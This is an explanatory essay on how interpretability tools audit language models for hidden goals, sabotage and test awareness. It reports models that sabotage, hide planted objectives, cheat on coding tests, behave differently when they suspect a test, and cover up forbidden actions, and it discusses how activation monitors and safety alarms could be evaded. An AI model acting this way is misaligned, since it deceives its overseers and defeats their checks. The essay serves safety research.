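Causal scrubbing also tests an explanation only on the inputs that researchers choose. It can reject a bad explanation of a behaviour they have noticed, but it doesn't search for new behaviours. For the model trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the hypothesis that the year has no effect would pass perfectly if every test prompt were dated 2023.

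### Auditing games

Auditing games, like the exercise Amodei described, are closer to a real search because the investigators don't know what flaw another team has planted. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had given the model a hidden objective of doing whatever it expected reward models to score highly. Reward models are automated scoring systems that developers use to train chatbots.

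According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, it acquired this objective by first training on invented documents about a nonexistent Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide why.

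Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. The result is encouraging for audits by people with full access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that worked in earlier versions of the game did so by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. A developer may not be able to trace a flaw so easily, because it can come from rare documents or from no particular document.

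People also can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore replaced human teams with auditing agents, AI models that question the target model, use tools and write a report. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Most auditing games measure only detection. To measure false alarms, researchers also need to include harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues did this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and with only two harmless models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent at the usual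 95 per cent confidence level.

### Reading the objective from activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the hidden objective without the training data. They used their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it had no information about the original game.

To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. The agent won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and no training data, but less than 3 per cent of the time without the autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the chocolate habit to the model's other habits.

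This is a clear improvement, although most audits still failed. At a detection rate of 15 per cent, one search that found nothing would lower a prior risk of 20 per cent only to about 17.5 per cent, even with no false alarms. Ten independent searches would have a combined detection rate of about 80 per cent. But searches with the same tool on the same model aren't independent, and they may all fail for the same reason.

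The choice of layer may be one reason. The winning autoencoder read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Results from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents. These agents usually found the documents quickly by searching for "reward model", and the autoencoder seemed to distract them from this.

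The descriptions often contain false statements about the model's input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these statements against the text, but they can't check a description of the model's reasoning in the same way. Barez and colleagues raise the related concern that a tool that puts activations into words may reconstruct the input text and then generate a plausible explanation from it. Such an explanation would reveal little about what the model did with the text.

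Researchers can test whether a tool responds to changes as it should, even without a known answer to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this approach to signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. These signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, tended to become rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and became more common when they steered the model towards recognising a test.

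But in one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than checking the model's own words did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, and some responses ran to thousands, so they often missed the relevant passage. Their figures are therefore useful for comparing conditions but don't give the true rate.

### When better tools don't help the auditor

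Testing a tool on a single planted objective gives little evidence of how it will do on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, using two methods to teach the behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

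With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent without examining the target model's internals. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. When the agent had to write such openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it did not use the tool for doing so in two thirds of runs.

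Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the target towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent, often because the target confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent pursued them.

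A tool can also reveal evidence that the agent fails to use. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. In another case involving hostility to AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. These results therefore measure the tool and agent together, and a more capable agent might get more from the same tools.

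These results also provide little information about false alarms. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. A run that named one real fault and nine imaginary ones would count as a success, but the same agent might report ten imaginary faults in a model with no real faults.

Reading activations may not be generally worse than asking questions. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which auditors who could only question the models couldn't identify the ones that deliberately performed below their ability.

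### From planted flaws to natural ones

How researchers plant a flaw strongly affects how easy it is to find. Averaged across tools, the agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type, if either, better resembles a model whose flaw arose by accident.

Sheshadri and colleagues think planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. They taught each behaviour through a short, narrow course of extra training, which earlier research suggests changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually over ordinary training might be spread more widely and share components with useful skills. Researchers can also plant only flaws they have thought of. In addition, the auditor in a game knows there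 is something to find.

A detection rate measured on planted flaws may overstate how often a method finds natural ones. It can still help in choosing between methods, since a tool that misses obvious planted flaws is unlikely to find subtle natural ones. The rate can also become less informative over time. If developers train a model until a detector stops flagging a problem, they may have taught the model to evade the detector, so a negative result is no longer good evidence that the problem is gone.

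### A five-part evaluation

Because each test covers only part of the problem, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability methods on five dimensions together.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Compare the scores with the results of ablation across many prompts |
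| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | Measure coverage and examine the prompts where it is poor |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the analysis with new random seeds, settings and rewordings |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablate them, and compare with random components |
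| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | See whether people predict the model's behaviour better with it than without it |

They want researchers to choose the behaviour and the baselines before applying the method, then report all five results, including failures. This would make it harder to publish only the measures on which a method does well. It would also separate accurate explanations from those that are only easy to understand.

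Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures could be equally reasonable, and that the success threshold for each measure may be arbitrary. Running every test, particularly those that need human volunteers, could cost too much for large studies. Results may also depend on the task, so a method that does well on factual questions could do badly on reasoning.

Most of these measures evaluate the components that a method has identified, so a method could score well and still miss a harmful circuit. To support a safety claim, developers would also need the method's detection and false-alarm rates.

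## What part does interpretability play in safety decisions?

Before a company releases a model, someone has to decide who may use it, for what, and with which safeguards. Operators of nuclear plants and railways often have to justify decisions like this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The setting matters because a model that is very good at finding software weaknesses might be safe enough for a bank's security team but not for the general public.

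A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones. To argue that a coding assistant won't sabotage the company using it, a developer could try to show that the assistant isn't able to, that it has no tendency to, or that someone would stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a critic can attack one without disputing the others. For example, a successful ablation might support the claim about tendencies, but it is no evidence that anyone is checking the assistant's work.

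Developers have usually been able to argue that weak models are safe because they lack the ability to do serious harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements as their capabilities become more dangerous. An early version of the policy said that the fourth level might require research that nobody had yet done, such as using interpretability to demonstrate mechanistically that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

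### An alarm that sabotage would have to trigger

Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, worked out what such a demonstration might look like. He was writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, but he stressed that the sketches were not an official plan and that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. The sketch based on interpretability has roughly four steps:

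1. Train a dictionary of features on the model's activations, and look for features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan.
2. Ablate those features in model organisms that commit sabotage. If the sabotage stops, conclude that it depended on the features.
3. Watch for the same features in the real model whenever anyone uses it, inside or outside the company.
4. If they become active more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

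If all this works, the model can't sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without triggering an alarm and a detailed review of the session. The ablations therefore have a new purpose, which is to check that the alarm monitors the right features. The developers ablate features only in the model organisms and disable nothing in the model that people use.

As a further check, Grosse proposed that one team try to build a misaligned model that could misbehave in a specific situation without any of the tests detecting it. He thought it implausible that a model would work out how to disguise its activations if training had never rewarded it for doing so, but noted that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption and that it wasn't yet clear how. One reader suggested testing this by asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature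 as inactive as possible. If newer models became steadily better at this task, the assumption would look doubtful.

Critics concentrated on the second step. Suppose that ablating a feature F stops the sabotage in all 20 of a developer's model organisms. F is then necessary for sabotage in those models on the prompts the developer tried, but the safety case needs F to be necessary for any sabotage the real model might commit. The real model might use an unknown combination of other features, a feature that the dictionary missed, or a mechanism that features describe badly. One critic expected the evidence to weaken as models improved, since a more capable model could presumably find more, and more inventive, ways to commit sabotage. The first step also has a difficulty, raised in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*: how to find features that should almost never be active in a safe model.

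A more sympathetic reader would be convinced if the feature were necessary in every case of sabotage, across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers found it without much searching through the examples of sabotage. A long search is likely to turn up something that fits those examples by chance. If both conditions were met, this reader would be at least 80 per cent confident that the alarm would catch any particular attempt. With good evidence of what the model had done, and a shutdown, the risk would fall more than fivefold, so a 1 per cent chance of successful sabotage would drop below 0.2 per cent.

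The same reader doubted that any feature would meet both conditions. The model organisms might also coordinate to commit all their test sabotage through one feature, so that developers would watch that feature and miss others. The reader also worried about false alarms. If a feature fires by mistake in one conversation in 10 million, and people have 100 million conversations with the model each day, there will be ten false alarms a day. The rule of withdrawing the model after a handful of alarms would then shut down a harmless model on its first day. Developers could relax the rule and review each session, but the reviewers would need another way to tell whether the model had meant harm.

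Organisations other than Anthropic have also worked on such arguments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started research on safety case sketches with two leading AI companies, and on interpretability-based evaluation with the safety organisation Apollo Research.

### What Anthropic's risk reports relied on

In October 2025, Anthropic published a complete argument about sabotage by a real model, Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they estimated the risk without arguing that it was below a preset level. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. An internal team and the outside evaluator METR both accepted that estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. According to Bowman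 (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the analysis took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

Interpretability contributed almost nothing to the safety argument for Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that it did not use tools for examining the model's internals "in any significant way". The argument relied on three other claims. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It was bad at hiding what it had done, even when told to. It also seemed to have no stable dangerous goals, judging by more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of conversation with testers. If a model is clumsy enough at sabotage, developers can expect to catch it without looking for its intentions in its activations.

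This argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic expected to need evidence from inside the models later. It hoped such evidence would give firmer assurance that a model was not deliberately undermining its evaluations. If Anthropic had not already deployed models similar to Opus 4, it would have worried more that Opus 4 was only pretending to be unreliable, and it would have wanted more of this evidence.

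Four months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave interpretability a small but definite role in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The report made four claims about the model.

| Claim | Main evidence | Contribution from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Training like this is unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | Experience with earlier models, and a review of what the training rewarded | Limited investigations of recent models gave some further reassurance |
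| The assessment found no such goals | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use, external testing | One of several sources |
| The model could not have hidden such goals | Frequent mistakes, and poor results on tests of covert sabotage | Steering against awareness of being tested, and an open-ended investigation |
| The model could not carry out complex sabotage unnoticed | Limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down | None |

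Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on the open-ended investigation. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that they would have found a harmful goal that was active in a wide variety of situations, but did not think they would have found one that was active only in situations they had not examined. The model that wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 had a flaw of the second kind, and a model sabotaged by tampering with its training data might too.

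Anthropic also rejected judging the model from its internals alone, because it did not understand them well enough. It compared this to the position of neuroscientists, who can't yet rule out that a person is lying. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a nearly identical document about the same model, adds that none of its first three claims would be sufficient alone.

Much of the argument still depended on the model's limitations. In a test where Opus 4.6 had to complete a hidden task while appearing to work only on another, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its written reasoning. At that rate, if attempts were independent, it would complete five such tasks in a row about once in 5,300 tries, compared with 59 per cent of tries for a model that succeeded 90 per cent of the time on each task. Anthropic described the test as fairly weak evidence, partly because it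 had not trained the model to do its best at sabotage.

The company had also tried parts of its auditing process on models with planted flaws, including those in the auditing games described earlier. These models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and researchers had worked hard to hide the flaw in only one of the exercises. Good results in these exercises are therefore not strong evidence that the same process would find flaws in a more capable model.

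In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports its tests of the models. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents of misconduct by models in cybersecurity evaluations.

The same document shows how developers can restrict a dangerous capability without ablating it. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users of Mythos face fewer restrictions, so a security researcher can use skills that Anthropic wants to keep from attackers. Because those skills remain in the model, the public's protection depends on the safeguards working.

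### Does the model behave well because it suspects a test?

In the February report, Anthropic called test awareness the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behavior in the test may not continue in real use. Developers can make tests more realistic, as Anthropic did by basing some on real work inside the company. They can also use interpretability to suppress the model's internal representation that it is being tested, then measure its behavior again.

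A simple version has four steps:

1. Collect activations from obvious tests and from conversations that look real, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction r.
2. Run the behavioural tests normally and record how often the model misbehaves.
3. Run them again while replacing each activation h at the chosen layer with h − αr, where α sets the strength of the push.
4. Compare the two rates of misconduct, and repeat the test with random directions to see how much any disturbance of that size would change them.

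Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with steering, the method used in the toxic persona experiments. It took steering directions from several sources and ran most of the evaluations its argument depended on both with and without them. Its report gives no figures for the comparison.

The figures would matter if, for example, a model never sabotaged its work when it suspected a test but did so 5 per cent of the time when it did not suspect one.

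| Condition | Runs in which the model suspects a test (per cent) | Sabotage per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 90 | 5 |
| Weak steering | 80 | 10 |
| Strong steering | 40 | 30 |
| Real use | 0 | 50 |

Strong steering exposes the problem but understates it, because the model still suspects a test in 40 per cent of runs. Weak steering would probably miss it. With 200 runs, the developers would expect one act of sabotage in the ordinary test and two with weak steering, a difference they couldn't distinguish from chance.

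When steering against test awareness does not change the model's behaviour, the result is therefore hard to interpret. The model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but the steering may also have been too weak, or the model may have recognised the test through a representation that the steering did not reach. Developers can tell when ablating the circuit behind an insult has failed, because the insults continue. If they fail to suppress test awareness, though, the model keeps behaving well and the result looks reassuring, so they need separate evidence that the model no longer suspected a test.

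More misconduct under steering is more informative, but it can have causes other than a hidden willingness to do harm. Strong enough steering can make a model incoherent, and an incoherent agent may delete files by accident. The steered direction may also represent suspicion in general. A model that stops noticing anything strange about a test message might then also fail to notice that an email is fraudulent, and send money to the fraudster because steering has made it gullible.

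The published figures mostly measure how often models recognise tests. In 2025, Anthropic found clear textual signs that Claude Opus 4 recognised it was being tested in about 5 per cent of automated audit conversations, and saw no significant change in its behaviour in those cases. Anthropic reported that explicit reasoning about tests moderately affected Opus 4.6's behaviour, mainly its willingness to help with misuse.

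More recent figures use the model's internals. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

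These percentages can't be compared with the 5 per cent for Opus 4, which counted only what the model wrote. They also come from audits designed to provoke misconduct, so they don't show how often a model suspects a test in ordinary use. And they depend on a judge's reading of internal evidence that may itself be wrong.

Cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts, and the model misbehaves in 10 of them. In 430, awareness of the test influenced some choice. If the model behaved well in all 430 only because of that awareness, the true rate of misconduct could be as high as 44 per cent. If the awareness affected only harmless choices, such as adding a remark about the scenario, the rate would stay at 1 per cent. It could be zero if the model misbehaved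 in those 10 cases because it thought it was playing along with a fiction. The awareness rate alone can't narrow that range, but results with and without suppression would help.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced in December 2026 that it had moved towards nearer-term safety work over the previous year. One reason was a concern that reading what models write would catch fewer problems as the models became more capable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

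This weakens an argument Anthropic used in February, whose fourth claim was that Opus 4.6 could not plan complex sabotage without writing the plan down, where a monitor might see it. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, developers must either find other evidence that the models can't plan in secret or look at their activations.

Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate misconduct after it happens. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had helped to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. They wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and what in its situation had influenced it. This is easier than proving that a behaviour is absent, because the investigators have the transcript and already know what the model did. They can suppress a suspected cause, rerun the situation,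 and see whether the model still does it. A successful explanation can help developers change the training, even if it covers only that incident.

Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools that turn activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoders described earlier. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but an imperfect monitor can still be valuable as a second check. Suppose that a monitor of the model's written output catches 90 of every 100 harmful actions, and an activation monitor catches 60 per cent of any group of them, including the 10 that the first monitor misses. Together they would miss 4 of the 100, compared with 40 for the activation monitor alone.

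In Grosse's sketch, the safety claim depended on the alarm not going off, so the alarm had to be one that sabotage could not avoid triggering. The monitors of 2026 only have to catch some of what the other defences miss, so they don't need a proof that any feature is necessary. But they support a much weaker claim, because the absence of an alarm adds only a little evidence that nothing is wrong.

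### What researchers expect interpretability to deliver

Amodei has the most ambitious practical hope, a diagnostic scan that reliably detects most of a model's problems. Such a scan might find a harmful goal without anyone guessing which prompt would trigger it, and it might detect from a model's activations that the model is lying in conversation. It might also work without a complete theory of the model, just as doctors can find a tumour on an MRI scan without a complete theory of the brain.

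Doctors learned to read medical scans by comparing thousands of them with what surgeons and pathologists later found. AI developers have very few confirmed cases of a model with a hidden harmful goal to use for comparison, and they planted most of those themselves. Interpretability methods also show only what is active in a model while researchers are examining it. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers did not expect to find harmful goals in Opus 4.6 that appeared only in situations they had not studied. They might still reach Amodei's goal of detecting most problems if most problems are active in ordinary situations.

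Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely. An honest model and one waiting for an opportunity to misbehave may behave identically in every test, but someone who understands the mechanism can still tell them apart. Similarly, a programmer can fix some bugs by trial and error but needs to trace the program step by step to find others. Gao also expects real understanding to carry over to new kinds of AI better than a collection of tricks that happened to work on the old ones.

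Gao's team used the circuits in its sparse models to predict a new kind of mistake, but such models need far more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability. A developer who has to decide about a release next month can't wait for that gap to close. Gao could reply that this is a reason to start early, since a method that takes ten years to develop won't be ready in time if everyone works on next month's problem.

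DeepMind's interpretability team now tries to solve specific problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. It chooses problems where it has an advantage over other researchers and measures its progress by experiment. The case for this approach rests partly on the team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Under this approach, a researcher would use a simple probe instead of a sparse autoencoder if the probe detected harmful requests better.

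Researchers get little feedback on some of the most important problems. They can measure whether a probe catches today's harmful requests, but not whether it would catch a future model that is deceiving them, because they have no confirmed example to test it on. They have to use a stand-in, such as a model trained to deceive, and argue that success on it will carry over to the real case. Gao's approach is meant to reduce this dependence on stand-ins, although no one has yet applied it to a model capable of serious deception.

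The sceptics doubt that either programme is a good use of scarce researchers. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field employs the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff. Stephen Casper has argued since 2023 that interpretability researchers too often judge a method by whether its explanations look convincing on simple examples. He wants them to show that the method helps engineers do something useful better than the alternatives do. The results of *AuditBench* support his argument, since the most useful tool there did not use the target model's internals.

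Casper's test is fair for problems that engineers can already specify, but it may be too strict for a tool meant to reveal problems nobody has thought to specify, because there is no agreed task for comparing such a tool with other methods. The OpenAI team's toxic persona feature became more active before behavioural tests showed any misalignment. That is the kind of advantage Casper asks for, though researchers have demonstrated it only for harmful training they carried out themselves.

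Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare large neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, and doubt that a mechanistic explanation of such a network could be short enough for a person to understand. Forecasters predict storms from pressure and temperature, without tracking every molecule of air. Hendrycks and Hiscott would similarly study broad patterns of activity across a network before trying to trace its individual parts.

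Researchers have explained some small circuits well enough to predict what happens when they are changed, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this view. But the objection fits current practice quite well. Developers can suppress test awareness by finding a direction in the activations and pushing against it, without knowing how the model recognises a test. They may not know what else the direction represents, or whether the model has another way of recognising the test. Broad patterns can therefore be useful for control without answering the questions that a mechanistic explanation was supposed to answer.

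In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), DeepMind's Neel Nanda argues that no current approach, whether it examines a model's internals or its behaviour, is likely to detect deception with high reliability. Researchers may miss part of the computation, and they have no good way to prove that deception is absent. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several safeguards, because a deceptive model that passes one kind of test may fail another.

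An extra layer of testing improves safety only if it catches models that the other layers miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of deceptive models and internal tests miss 70 per cent. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 14 per cent (0.2 × 0.7). If every deceptive model that passes the behavioural tests also has unusually well-hidden internal signs, the combined figure stays at 20 per cent. If the internal tests catch every model that the behavioural tests miss, it could fall to zero. Developers can estimate the overlap with model organisms, as long as they include some that have already passed the behavioural tests. Without such an estimate, they don't know how much safer the internal tests have made the decision to release the model.
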